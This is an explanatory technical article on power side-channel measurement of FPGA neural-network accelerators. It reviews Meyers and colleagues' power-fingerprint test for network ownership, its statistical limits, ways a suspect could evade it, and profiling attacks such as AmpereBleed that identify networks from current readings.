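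In five seconds, the monitor provides 5 ÷ 0.035, or about 143 readings. A delay sensor that takes a reading on every tick of a 100-megahertz clock provides 500 million, about 3.5 million times as many. If an inference takes 1 millisecond, the accelerator can complete 35 of them between two updates, so the monitor's readings cannot show the separate layers. They can still show how heavily a network loads the chip over repeated runs, which was enough for *AmpereBleed* to recognise networks from a known list.

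An owner's test would be harder to run this way because it depends on the power draw for particular inputs. The owner would have to keep the accelerator working on one input for at least 35 milliseconds to get one new reading.

### Physical probes

Moini and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a binary neural network in which an oscilloscope measured the voltage across a 1-ohm resistor in the FPGA's supply line. Other teams connected an oscilloscope to a supply pin or held an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Meyers also used a 1-ohm shunt resistor in a separate study of how altered weights raise a whole board's power consumption. The voltage across a 1-ohm resistor in volts equals the current in amperes, so he could multiply it by the voltage across the board to get the power.

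The INA226 works on the same principle as this shunt resistor, but the manufacturer has already installed it and connected it to the processor, while Meyers had to insert a resistor and connect an oscilloscope. A good oscilloscope can take billions of readings per second and needs no space on the FPGA, but its user needs physical access to the board. A cloud customer doesn't have that access, but the owner of a device that runs a suspect network, such as a camera bought in a shop, does.

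The table below shows what researchers have used each setup to do: pick a network from a known list, check whether a network is the owner's, or work out an unknown structure. Two entries need explanation. Meyers does not name the type of sensor in his ownership test, though he refers to earlier work on TDCs. The entry for ring oscillators relies on *LeakyDSP*, in which Zhang and colleagues list them as the sensor used in the cloud attack by Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues.

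| Setup | Access needed | Readings per second | Identification question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC | A circuit on the same chip | 25 million (Drewes and colleagues) to 200 million (Meyers) | Unknown structure; probably also the owner's check (Meyers) |
| Ring oscillator | A circuit on the same chip, where the provider allows loops | 2 million in an attack on encryption | Unknown structure (Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues) |
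| Routing delay sensor | A circuit on the same chip | 200 million (Spielmann and colleagues) | None in its original tests, which targeted encryption keys |
| INA226 current monitor | An ordinary program on the board's processor | About 29 by default, up to 500 with administrator rights | Picking from a known list (*AmpereBleed*, Zhang and colleagues) |
| Probe or added shunt resistor | Physical access to the board | Depends on the oscilloscope, up to billions | Unknown structure (Gupta and colleagues) |

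## How can an owner test whether a remote accelerator runs its network?

An owner can test a remote accelerator by sending it challenges, which are inputs designed to make the owner's network draw distinctly high power in some cases and distinctly low power in others. If the measured power follows the predicted pattern, the accelerator is probably running the owner's network. Meyers, Hefenbrock and colleagues introduced this test in *Remote Identification of Neural Network FPGA Accelerators by Power Fingerprints* (2023), and Meyers later reprinted the paper in his thesis.

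### Fingerprints that use a network's answers

Most earlier fingerprints compare answers. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, use inputs close to a network's decision boundary. The network gives each class *t* a score *Z<sub>t</sub>* and answers with the highest-scoring class. To make one fingerprint input, the owner picks two classes, *i* and *j*, and adjusts an input to minimise

$$\text{ReLU}(Z_i - Z_j + k) + \text{ReLU}\left(\max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t - Z_i\right)$$

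where ReLU(*s*) is *s* if *s* is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum reaches zero once class *j* leads class *i* by at least *k* and no other class beats *i*. The search stops there, so the network answers *j*, but only narrowly. With a small *k*, unrelated networks often give a different answer, but slight retraining of a stolen copy can change its answer too. With a larger *k*, a retrained copy is more likely to keep its answer, but so many unrelated networks may agree that the input proves little.

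The owner sends *n* of these inputs to the suspect service and counts the *m* answers that match its own network's. If *m*/*n* reaches a threshold, the owner treats the service as a likely copy. Cao and colleagues used 100 inputs. Their method leaves the network unchanged, whereas a watermark requires the owner to train the network to give secret answers to certain inputs. They cite a watermark of only 20 inputs that lowered an image network's accuracy by 0.5%.

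*Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) divides fingerprinting into choosing the inputs, extracting features from the outputs, and deciding whether the features match. In the power test, the owner also sends special inputs and applies a threshold, but extracts the features from the power draw.

Meyers objects that these fingerprints require the suspect network's outputs, are limited to classification, and may reveal sensitive information about the training data. He also considers them unsuitable for cloud services that the owner can only use as a black box. This seems too strong, because IPGuard needs only one label per input, which a customer of a classification service normally receives. The objection about classification is also weaker now, because the fingerprint in *LiteGuard* (2026) doesn't depend on the type of task, although it still analyses the suspect network's outputs.

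The power test is most useful when the owner cannot see the network's outputs. For example, a service that inspects machine parts might combine the network's scores with other checks and return only a repair price. The owner could still send photographs and, with access to a sensor, record the accelerator's power draw.

### Predicting power from the weights

The owner has to predict which inputs will draw high power on a circuit that it has never seen. Meyers and colleagues therefore ignore the shape of the trace, which depends on the folding, and predict the total over a whole inference, which should depend on it much less. Their formula for a network with *L* layers is

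$$P(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( \lVert W^l x^{l-1} \rVert_1 + \lVert \varphi(W^l x^{l-1}) \rVert_1 \right)$$

Here *x*<sup>0</sup> is the input *x*, and *x*<sup>*l*−1</sup> is the list of numbers that layer *l* receives. *W*<sup>*l*</sup> is the layer's table of weights, with one row per neuron. Multiplying the two gives the weighted sums, and φ turns them into activations. The bars with a subscript 1 mean adding up absolute values, so for each layer the formula adds the absolute values of the weighted sums and of the activations. The owner only needs to know which inputs should draw more power than others, so it doesn't matter that the result is not in watts.

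For example, take two networks that each have one layer of two neurons. Let φ be 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. Network A has the weight rows (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and network B has (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1).

| Input | Network | Weighted sums | Activations | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | A | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| (1, 1, 0) | B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
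| (1, 0, 0) | B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

An owner cannot distinguish the networks using the input (1, 0, 0), because both give the same activations and the same predicted power. But A should draw more power on (1, 1, 0) than on (1, 0, 0), while B should draw less. An owner can check which input draws more power without knowing how many watts either circuit uses.

The formula adds up values, but a circuit draws power when bits change. Meyers and colleagues connect the two by assuming that every bit starts at 0. If four wires go from 0000 to 1110, three bits change, which matches the number of ones in the final value. If the previous input had left the wires at 1100, only one bit would change. Without a common starting point, the circuit could draw different amounts of power for the same challenge, depending on the previous input.

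Even with a reset, the formula is only a rough guide. Reversing every weight in the earlier binary neuron changes its weighted sum from 2 to −2, so the two neurons have the same absolute sum even though the original turns on three times as many gates. The activation part of the formula separates them slightly if φ outputs 0 and 1, because it adds 1 for the original neuron and 0 for the reversed one. It doesn't separate them if φ outputs −1 and +1, which have the same absolute value. Elsewhere in his thesis, Meyers uses an estimate that replaces negative sums with zero. It gives 2 for the original neuron and 0 for the reversed one, which puts them in the same order as the gate counts.

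### Why use inputs unlike the training data?

Ordinary images of digits failed to single out one network, so Meyers and colleagues design challenges that lie far from the training data. They hypothesize that a network with enough parameters behaves unpredictably there. Two curves that pass through the same ten points can go in different directions beyond the last one. Similarly, training makes networks agree on familiar images, but their behaviour elsewhere may depend mostly on chance factors such as their random starting weights. The owner can still calculate what its own network will do because it knows the weights.

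Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that networks trained from different starting weights make highly correlated predictions on familiar data, but that the starting weights sometimes have a large effect on accuracy on unfamiliar data. This is only indirect evidence that such networks differ in power draw, since two networks could differ in accuracy and still draw similar amounts of power.

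Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found evidence against the hypothesis in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested image and text networks on eight datasets and found that predictions often moved towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was usually close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. In networks trained on digits and small colour images, they traced the effect to the later layers, where the products of weights and activations shrank until the fixed biases dominated. The power formula adds up these products. If binary networks behave similarly, unfamiliar images might lower the power of every network, which would not help to identify any of them.

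However, Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are optimised to make a network fail. Challenges come from a similar search, so they may be exceptions too. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs of another pattern, in which ReLU networks become linear far from their training data, so their outputs can keep growing. This probably matters less for challenges, because pixel values must stay within their valid range.

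The test may not need the strong form of the hypothesis. In the digit reader's first layer with random weights, an arbitrary image turns on about 25,088 gates, with a standard deviation of 112. The owner can design an image that turns on more gates by giving each pixel the sign that most of its 64 weights share. The majority exceeds the minority by about 6.4 weights on average, so each pixel turns on about 3.2 more gates than usual. Over 784 pixels, this adds about 2,500 gates, or 22 standard deviations. On a network with unrelated weights, the same image would behave like an arbitrary one, and its count would usually stay within a few hundred of 25,088.

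In this example, the designed image works because it fits one set of weights. It would work even if networks behaved predictably on unfamiliar inputs. Real networks trained for the same task may share some patterns in their weights, so an image that exploits those patterns could draw high power on all of them. Using an image unlike the training data may help the owner avoid this.

### Designing the challenges

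The owner designs all the challenges together, as a set *C*. Meyers and colleagues score the set on how far it is from the training data, how widely its predicted power values spread, how tightly those values cluster at the two extremes, and how diverse its images are.

The distance score is

$$\lambda_{\text{distance}} = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\lVert c - x \rVert_2^2\right]$$

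The score for a challenge *c* is its squared difference from a training image *x*, summed over all pixels and averaged over the training data *D*. Suppose a pixel has an average brightness of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ignoring a constant that is the same in both cases, making the pixel white adds 205² = 42,025 to the score, while making it black adds 50² = 2,500. Maximizing the score therefore moves each pixel towards the extreme that is farther from its average.

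This score is a crude measure of unfamiliarity because it depends only on the distance from the average training image. A challenge can therefore score well and still resemble one unusual training image. Used alone, the score would also produce the same image for every network trained on the same data. But when Meyers and colleagues removed it, the challenges no longer distinguished one network from others.

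The spread score is the difference between the highest and lowest predicted power in the set:

$$\lambda_{\text{spread}} = P_{\max} - P_{\min}$$

A wide spread makes the difference easier to detect through noise. But a set could score well with one very high challenge, one very low challenge and 126 in between, whose responses would be hard to classify. The clustering score penalises challenges in the middle:

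$$\lambda_{\text{cluster}} = -\sum_{c \in C} \min\{\,|P(c) - P_{\min}|,\ |P_{\max} - P(c)|\,\}$$

If four challenges have predicted powers of 0, 4, 6 and 10, their spread is 10 and their clustering score is −(0 + 4 + 4 + 0) = −8. If the values are 0, 1, 9 and 10, the spread stays at 10 but the clustering score improves to −2. The score does not require equal numbers of high and low challenges, but the owner should keep the groups about equal. Otherwise, a network that responded almost the same way to every challenge could match most of the predictions.

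The easiest way to get perfect clustering would be to copy one high image and one low image many times. The diversity score is meant to prevent this by rewarding differences between the challenges:

$$\lambda_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{(c,\,c') \in C \times C} \lVert c - c' \rVert_2^2$$

Here |*C*| is the number of challenges, and the sum covers every pair. If all the challenges were identical, the score would be zero, but a set with a high score can still contain duplicates. For example, 64 copies of one black-and-white pattern and 64 copies of its negative would reach the highest possible score, because every pixel would be black in half of the images and white in the other half. The owner would then have only two different tests among the 128 challenges. Starting the search from random images probably makes this less likely.

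The search maximises a weighted sum of the four scores:

$$\alpha_1\lambda_{\text{distance}} + \alpha_2\lambda_{\text{spread}} + \alpha_3\lambda_{\text{cluster}} + \alpha_4\lambda_{\text{diversity}}$$

The scores are on different scales, so the owner chooses the positive constants α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>4</sub> to stop any one score from dominating.

The owner starts with random images and calculates the gradient, which is how much the weighted sum would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. The owner then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the sum, moves any value outside the valid range back to the nearest limit, and repeats.

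The two small networks above show how this search adapts to the weights, producing different challenges from the same starting image. An owner who wants a high-power input might start from (1, 0, 0) and allow pixel values from 0 to 1. For network A, the weighted sums grow if either of the first two pixels gets brighter. The first is already at 1, so the search raises the second and arrives at (1, 1, 0). For network B, a brighter second pixel makes the sums smaller. That pixel is already at 0 and can't be lowered, so the input stays at (1, 0, 0).

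Binary activations make the gradient harder to calculate. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is almost always zero and cannot guide the search. In a related power model, Meyers solves a similar problem with a straight-through estimator, which ignores such steps when calculating the gradient.

Meyers and colleagues generated 128 challenges for each network. They ran the search for 50,000 rounds with Adam, a standard method that adapts the step size for each pixel, and kept the best set. To save time, they estimated the distance score in each round from 128 training samples. The search runs entirely on the owner's computer, so the hardware user sees nothing until the challenges arrive.

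Their objective has no setting like IPGuard's *k* for making the fingerprint survive small changes to the network. An owner looking for a retrained copy could try adding one, for example by averaging the predicted power over several slightly retrained versions of its own network.

### Checking the responses

The owner cannot rely on the accelerator to start each inference with all its bits at 0. Meyers notes that FINN accelerators keep their intermediate values after an inference, and a remote customer cannot reset the chip. Before each challenge, the owner therefore sends the challenge with the lowest predicted power, which sets as many bits as possible to 0 if the accelerator is running the owner's network. Sending 128 challenges therefore takes 256 inferences. Some bits may stay at 1, but they should be the same ones each time, so the responses remain comparable.

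If another customer's request arrives between the reset and the challenge, the challenge no longer starts from the intended state. The formula ignores the extra bits that change when a folded layer's units switch between neurons, so it may be less accurate for heavily folded accelerators.

The owner records a power trace for each challenge and reduces it to a total. Before totalling, Meyers and colleagues discard the parts of the traces where the responses to high and low challenges differ too little. They do not say whether the owner should choose the remaining parts using its own accelerator or the suspect one. Parts chosen using the owner's accelerator may not suit a suspect accelerator with a different folding, which does the same work at different times. Choosing them using the suspect accelerator could amplify chance differences between the responses to high and low challenges.

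The owner then sets a boundary between high and low responses. Meyers and colleagues place it between the lowest response to a high challenge and the highest response to a low challenge. The matching rate is the share of challenges whose response falls on the predicted side of the boundary. The table below shows invented responses to four high and four low challenges, with the boundary halfway between the lowest high-challenge response and the highest low-challenge response.

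| Case | Responses to high challenges | Responses to low challenges | Boundary | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's network | 52, 49, 51, 47 | 33, 36, 31, 38 | 42.5 | 8 of 8 |
| Another network | 44, 36, 41, 39 | 42, 37, 45, 35 | 40.5 | 4 of 8 |
| Owner's network with one faulty reading | 52, 49, 51, 20 | 33, 36, 31, 38 | 29 | 3 of 8 |

Because the boundary comes from the suspect accelerator's own responses, the owner does not need to know its normal power level. If a change in temperature raises every response by 10, the boundary also rises by 10 and the matching rate stays the same. But only two responses determine the boundary, so a single faulty reading can ruin the test, as in the last row. Averaging repeated measurements makes this less likely. A boundary halfway between the median responses of the two groups would be even safer. In the last row, this boundary would be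 42.25, and seven of the eight responses would match.

A network unrelated to the challenges should match about half of them by chance. Meyers and colleagues require a 90% match for a positive identification, or at least 116 of 128 challenges. If each match were an independent coin toss, an unrelated network would reach this threshold less than once in 10<sup>22</sup> tests. The real false-positive rate is higher, because similar challenges tend to succeed or fail together and networks trained on the same data may respond alike.

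Meyers and colleagues measure how well the test separates networks with the matching rate gap, which is the matching rate of the right network minus the highest matching rate among the wrong ones. If the right network scores 98% and three others score 45%, 52% and 61%, the gap is 37 percentage points. Testing more wrong networks can shrink the gap but never widen it, so a gap based on a few networks may be too large. Cao and colleagues also wanted a wide gap between copies and unrelated networks, because an owner may encounter networks that were not in the experiment.

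An owner can estimate this gap before testing a suspect by running the challenges on its own network and on others trained for the same task. It can then choose a threshold between their matching rates. The owner cannot calculate the gap from a single suspect, because it does not yet know whether that network is its own.

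## How well has the owner's test worked, and how far can it be trusted?

Meyers and his colleagues tried the owner's test on ten binary networks running on FINN accelerators. Five were fully connected networks with 64 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The other five were convolutional networks similar to VGG, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Networks in the same group had the same structure and task, so the fingerprint had to come from their weights.

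The team used two ZCU104 FPGA boards and kept one in a climate chamber. The accelerator ran at 50 megahertz and five sensors elsewhere on the chip ran at 100 megahertz, so each sensor took two readings per accelerator clock cycle. Each test took 256 inferences, counting the resets, and the team averaged 20 repeats.

Each network received its own challenges and those designed for the other four networks in its group, which makes 25 combinations per group. The team ran all of these on the first board at room temperature and on the second board at 0, 20 and 45°C (the boards' maximum), for a total of 200 checks.

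### Matching rates

In the earlier attempt with ordinary MNIST images, the sensors could not distinguish networks of the same structure, so the later success must be due to the designed challenges. This makes the later results more convincing. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Networks | Board and temperature | Lowest match, right network | Highest match, wrong network | Average gap | Smallest gap |
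|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | First, about 20°C | 100% | 56% | 46 | 44 |
| Digits | Second, 0°C | 100% | 59% | 43 | 41 |
| Digits | Second, 20°C | 100% | 58% | 45 | 42 |
| Digits | Second, 45°C | 100% | 63% | 44 | 37 |
| Photographs | First, about 20°C | 100% | 69% | 36 | 31 |
| Photographs | Second, 0°C | 91% | 66% | 36 | 31 |
| Photographs | Second, 20°C | 100% | 70% | 39 | 30 |
| Photographs | Second, 45°C | 95% | 66% | 37 | 29 |

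The right network matched all 128 of its challenges in 37 of the 40 checks. In the other three, it matched 98%, 95% and 91%, all for photograph networks on the second board at 0 or 45°C. Wrong networks matched an average of 50% in the digit group and 56% in the photograph group, and none exceeded 70%. A threshold of 90% therefore gave the correct verdict in all 200 checks.

The published gaps compare five challenge sets on one running network. An owner instead has one challenge set and various networks that might be running. Recalculating the gaps for the owner's case from the published matching rates makes little difference, raising the smallest from 29 points to 30.

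The average gap changed by at most 3 points between boards and temperatures. Meyers attributes the three imperfect matches to temperature, which shifts the traces. But an equal shift in every response would also move the boundary between high and low, so it wouldn't change any match. The cause was probably less uniform, such as a drift during the test or a single faulty reading.

Temperature can affect more than the average level of a trace. In *Temperature Impact on Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on Shared FPGAs*, Glamočanin, Bazaz and colleagues found that a TDC's readings rose with temperature on one type of FPGA and fell on another. They also trained classifiers to recognise what a small processor on an FPGA was executing. The better classifiers reached about 95% accuracy when the team recorded all the traces of one class before starting the next, but about 78% when the team alternated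 between classes. Recording one class at a time had let the classifiers partly learn which temperature went with which class, and neither subtracting the average nor rescaling the traces removed the problem.

An owner could make the same mistake by sending all the high challenges first and all the low ones afterwards. If the chip warmed up in between, the two groups of responses would separate whichever network was running. Meyers and his colleagues do not give the order of their challenges, but their results suggest they avoided this mistake, because it would have raised the matching rates of the wrong networks too. Alternating high and low challenges would rule it out.

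### How much do 200 checks prove?

Zero errors in a small experiment is compatible with a noticeable error rate. If a test errs with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent checks without an error with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the experiment cannot reasonably exclude:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The team paired a network with its own challenges in 40 of the 200 checks, so the test could still miss up to 7% of genuine matches. The other 160 checks used mismatched pairs, so it could still make false accusations in up to 2% of such cases. These limits are too low because the team repeated the same pairs in four conditions. Counting each pair once leaves 10 matching pairs and 40 mismatched ones, which raises the limits to 26% and 7%.

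The matching rates are more informative than the verdicts, and they suggest that false accusations are unlikely. The closest wrong network matched about 90 of 128 challenges, but passing required 116. If a wrong network had a 70% chance of matching each challenge, and the challenges were independent, it would pass about 2 times in 100 million.

The challenges for a network probably aren't independent, because they all come from one search that uses one set of weights. Many of them may test the same few patterns. Meyers noticed that, at least in the greyscale images, some areas of the high challenges appear reversed in the low ones. A wrong network that happened to respond as predicted to such an area would match many challenges at once.

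The published rates support this suspicion, at least for the photograph networks. With 128 independent challenges, matching rates should scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The rates for the wrong digit networks came close, at 5.1 points, but those for the wrong photograph networks scattered by 6.7. Some resemblances also persisted across conditions. The first photograph network matched 63%, 66%, 70% and 66% of the fourth network's challenges in the four conditions. Luck in one condition wouldn't have carried over to the other three, so the two networks must respond somewhat alike.

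If all the extra scatter came from overlap between challenges, the 128 challenges would provide only as much evidence as about 55 independent ones. A wrong network with a 70% chance per challenge would then pass about once in 5,000 tests. That is still rare, but nearly 10,000 times as likely as in the first calculation.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the 70% figure applies to the networks an owner would encounter. The experiment compared each network with only four others, which had different starting weights. In practice, two honest companies often start from the same public network and adapt it to similar tasks, so their networks may share most of their weights. Nobody has measured how often such related networks match each other's challenges. They would be the most important wrong networks to test, since an owner could easily mistake one for a stolen copy.

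The perfect score is weaker evidence for the 90% threshold than it seems, because the team chose the threshold after seeing these results. The lowest genuine match was 91%, or 116 or 117 of the 128 challenges, so it passed with at most one challenge to spare. A 95% threshold would have rejected it. An 80% threshold would have separated the ten networks equally well and tolerated more bad readings, but a wrong network with a 70% chance of matching each challenge would then pass about once in 200 tests, even if the challenges were independent. Choosing between these thresholds requires a second experiment, with new networks and a threshold fixed in advance.

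The trimming of the traces raises a similar question, because the team chose which parts to keep separately for each suspect network, which could have made wrong networks appear to match. The digit networks' average of 50% suggests that this didn't happen much, but it is unclear whether it happened with the photograph networks, which averaged 56%.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a second experiment. *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, a 2026 conference poster by Meyers, repeats the result of "100% identification accuracy" and cites only the 2023 paper by Meyers and colleagues for it. The Karlsruhe library's record of that paper lists only two or three citations, depending on the database. So the evidence for this test still comes from one research group, which tried it on ten networks and one type of board.

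### Altered copies and different circuits

A thief is unlikely to run an exact copy on the owner's circuit. Meyers and his colleagues designed the test to work with any folding, but in their 200 checks they varied only the network, the challenges, the board and the temperature. No published result covers an accelerator that someone else built from the same weights with a different folding. This seems the most serious gap in the evidence, because the owner normally doesn't know how the suspect's circuit works.

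The team also reported no tests on copies that a thief had fine-tuned (trained a little further), pruned (stripped of some weights) or converted to another number format. Meyers describes the fingerprint as sensitive to such changes, but there is reason to doubt this for small ones. In the earlier example of a digit reader with random weights, a designed image turned on about 2,500 more gates in the first layer than an arbitrary image did. Reversing one weight changes that surplus by a single gate. Even if fine-tuning reversed one weight in ten at random, the surplus would shrink only to about 2,000 gates, which is still 18 standard deviations. On this rough calculation, the test would help an owner find lightly altered stolen copies but would not reveal that they had been altered. However, real fine-tuning doesn't reverse weights at random, and changes in one layer alter what the later layers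 receive.

The best evidence that power can reveal small alterations comes from a simpler chip. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) measured the power draw of a microcontroller running four small networks. They recorded 500 traces of the unaltered network on a fixed input and used one as a template. Later they ran the same input five times, calculated how closely each new trace followed the template, and tested statistically whether the similarity had dropped. They made 1,200 altered copies, some retrained to contain a hidden trigger, some fine-tuned on false labels and some with a few changed weights. The test detected all of them and raised no false alarms in 400 checks on unaltered networks. In a separate trial, it also detected single-bit changes.

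Paul and Zuzak had several advantages over the owner of a stolen network. They measured the current directly through a resistor, marked the start and end of each layer with a signal, and compared a device with its own earlier behaviour. Their method needs a new template for every device, recorded while the network is known to be genuine, and an owner who suspects a pirate has no such recording. The owner's test also reduces each trace to a total and then to "high" or "low", which discards most of the detail that *Michscan* uses.

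A power test on an FPGA can detect one kind of alteration very well and another very poorly. *Hardware Integrity Checking on an FPGA through Power Side-Channel Analysis* (Vuong, 2026) used a routing delay sensor to look for changes in an encryption circuit. It measured success with the F1 score, which combines missed changes and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. The score was 0.99 when a step of the encryption was removed, but only 0.246 in one case and 0.611 in another when a small malicious circuit was added next to the encryption circuit.

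Research on fingerprints that use a network's answers has gone further here. *LiteGuard* reports separate results for pruning, several kinds of fine-tuning, and distillation, in which a thief trains a new network to imitate the stolen one. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) seeks a compromise between making the fingerprint survive changes to a copy and keeping it from matching independently trained networks. The method estimates the limits for both requirements from a collection of altered copies and a collection of unrelated networks, then chooses a setting between those limits. An owner could choose the power test's threshold in the same way. Distillation would be particularly hard for the power test to detect, because the imitation can give the same answers with completely different weights.

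The experiment also covered only binary networks. With larger number formats, adding up values no longer approximates the number of bits that change. In the usual 8-bit format, +1 is 00000001 and −1 is 11111111. If the wires start at 0, writing +1 changes one bit and writing −1 changes eight, but the power formula gives both the same weight because it uses absolute values. The test may still work on 4-bit or 8-bit networks, but someone would first have to develop and test a better formula.

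### A suspect who doesn't cooperate

In the experiment, the research team acted as the hardware user. It sent each challenge directly to the accelerator, in the right order, while nobody else was using the service. A commercial service may resize or compress every image before passing it to the network, which could blur the fine patterns in a challenge. Other customers' requests could also undo the resets.

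A pirate could do the test much more harm by refusing unusual inputs. Challenges are easy to filter out because their design moves them away from the training data. Another experiment by Meyers suggests that an accelerator's operator could find them with little extra hardware. He used voltage sensors on the chip to measure its power draw and detect inputs unlike the training data. When set to accept 95% of ordinary digits, the detector accepted no images of random noise. It used 60 lookup tables, about 0.03% of those on the chip, and the sensors took up almost another 1%. Meyers did not try it on challenges, but their extreme power draw might make them even easier to detect.

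Challenges closer to the training data would have a better chance of getting past the same detector, which let through 67% of digits with distortions such as added lines or rotation. But when Meyers and his colleagues removed the score that pushes challenges away from the training data, the fingerprint was no longer unique. The owner therefore needs challenges that both single out a network and pass a filter, and nobody has shown that such challenges exist.

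The detector raises its alarm while the inference is running, so the owner might still record part of the trace. But a full test takes 5,120 inferences, and a pirate who notices the first few can block the account. The owner could spread the requests over several accounts and many days, but this would risk more temperature drift and more interruptions by other customers.

A pirate could also slow the owner down by adding noise. If extra circuits double the random variation in the traces, the owner needs four times as many inferences for the same precision, or 20,480 instead of 5,120. Other customers' circuits on a shared chip could unintentionally have a similar effect. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* amplified the victim's power signal to make it easier to detect, and notes that the effect of competing activity on any particular commercial platform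 still needs measuring.

The suspect may also be innocent and the owner dishonest. False claims are a recognised problem for fingerprints, and *FIT-Print* (2025) proposes a fingerprint designed to resist them. In the power test, the accuser chooses the challenges, the parts of the traces to keep and the threshold. The failed attempt with MNIST images suggests how an accuser could abuse this freedom, by choosing inputs that make many networks draw high or low power and so produce a "match" with a network the accuser has never owned. A court or arbitrator could require the accuser to hand over the challenges and all the rules before anyone records a trace, and could then run the same challenges on unrelated networks. The accused would also want the challenges run on other networks adapted from the same public model.

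### Who would install the sensors?

In the experiment, the researchers placed the accelerator and the five sensors on the chip as parts of one design. A pirate has no reason to leave room for the owner's sensors. If the cloud provider divided its FPGAs among customers, the owner could rent a share of the pirate's chip, but would have to be assigned to that particular chip. Vuong describes cloud centres as hesitant to divide chips this way because of the security risks.

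The provider could solve most of these problems. It could put sensors in the part of the FPGA that it controls. Paul and Zuzak make the more general point that their own method cannot work on current cloud platforms but could if providers offered sufficiently detailed voltage or power readings. The provider could also tell the owner which FPGA processed each challenge. This matters because a busy service may spread requests over many machines, and a reset input on one chip has no effect on a challenge on another. Finally, the provider could hold back other customers' requests during the test.

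But a provider willing to do all this might have simpler ways to help. It could search the suspect's uploaded files for a copy of the owner's weights, without using sensors. The power test would still be useful if those files were encrypted, the weights were hard to recover from the bitstream, or the provider's contract forbade opening the files. It would let the provider hand over a limited set of power readings instead of a customer's files. The provider would have to record only during the owner's requests, since Meyers showed in other experiments that such traces can reveal the images a network is processing.

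Licensing avoids much of this difficulty, because the owner can make sensors a condition of the contract and record reference traces on the licensee's hardware before it goes into service. The licensee could still tamper with the sensors or their readings. An owner with physical access to the device could use a probe instead, but Meyers and his colleagues used only on-chip sensors in their 2023 experiment and left external measurements for future work.

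## Can an outsider recognise a network by comparing traces with known examples?

An outsider can recognise a network by comparing traces if it is one of a known set that the outsider has already recorded under similar conditions. In *AmpereBleed*, Zhang and colleagues identified the right network out of 39 in 99.7% of their tests, using only an ordinary program on the processor beside the FPGA. Unlike the owner, an outsider doesn't need the network's weights or specially designed inputs. But the method can only identify networks the outsider has recorded, and nobody has shown that it works as well on other boards, on retrained networks or on chips doing several jobs at once.

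### How profiling works

Profiling takes four steps:

1. The outsider runs each known network on a similar device, records power traces and labels each trace with the network's name.
2. The outsider reduces each trace to features, which are numbers such as the average current.
3. A classifier learns which feature values go with which name.
4. The outsider records the unknown network, calculates the same features and gets a name from the classifier.

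Labelled traces are easy to get when the hardware and the networks are public. AMD offers the DPU with a library of ready-made networks, and Zhang and colleagues list their ZCU102 board at $3,234. Labelled traces are harder to get on shared cloud FPGAs. Drewes and colleagues suggest that an attacker could open two accounts and try to place a sensor from one and a known circuit from the other on the same chip. Alternatively, the attacker could record the traces on local boards of the same type.

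The table below gives invented features for three known networks and one new trace, in milliamperes.

| Trace | Average current | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1,400 | 60 |
| Network B | 1,900 | 150 |
| Network C | 1,950 | 40 |
| New trace | 1,930 | 145 |

A very simple classifier calculates how far the new trace is from each known one:

$$d = \sqrt{(\text{difference in averages})^2 + (\text{difference in standard deviations})^2}$$

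The distance is 537 for A, 30 for B and 107 for C, so the classifier returns B. If it had compared only the averages, it would have returned C, whose average is only 20 milliamperes away.

Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of test traces for which the classifier's top prediction is right. Top-5 accuracy counts a result as right if the correct network is among its five most likely predictions. Researchers often use cross-validation to avoid testing a classifier on traces it was trained on. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide the traces into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been tested on once. All ten parts come from the same experiment, so a high score doesn't show that the classifier would work on another board or in another month.

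### Thirty-nine networks on one board

Zhang and colleagues ran 39 image-recognition networks from AMD's library on the DPU for five seconds each. The networks came from seven families and ranged from small ones such as MobileNet-V1 and SqueezeNet to large ones such as VGG-19. While each network processed photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, the spying program read the board's current, voltage and power monitors. The team ran this program and the one that started the DPU on different processor cores to limit interference. The attacker in their scenario sends the queries and therefore knows when the network is running.

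AMD encrypts the DPU's design files, so an outsider cannot look up how the DPU schedules its calculations. The outsider can still use profiling, because it only requires the traces to differ from network to network and works even if the outsider can't explain why they differ.

The team used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts traces with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a reading is above 1,700 milliamperes. The training procedure chooses tests that leave the groups as unmixed as possible, which it measures with the Gini impurity:

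$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the group's traces that come from network *i*. A group split equally between two networks has an impurity of 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5, and a group from a single network has an impurity of 0. A single tree easily fits accidental details of its training traces. Zhang and colleagues therefore built 100 trees, each at most 32 tests deep and trained on a different random sample of the traces, and combined their predictions.

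They trained a separate classifier for each kind of reading and checked it with tenfold cross-validation:

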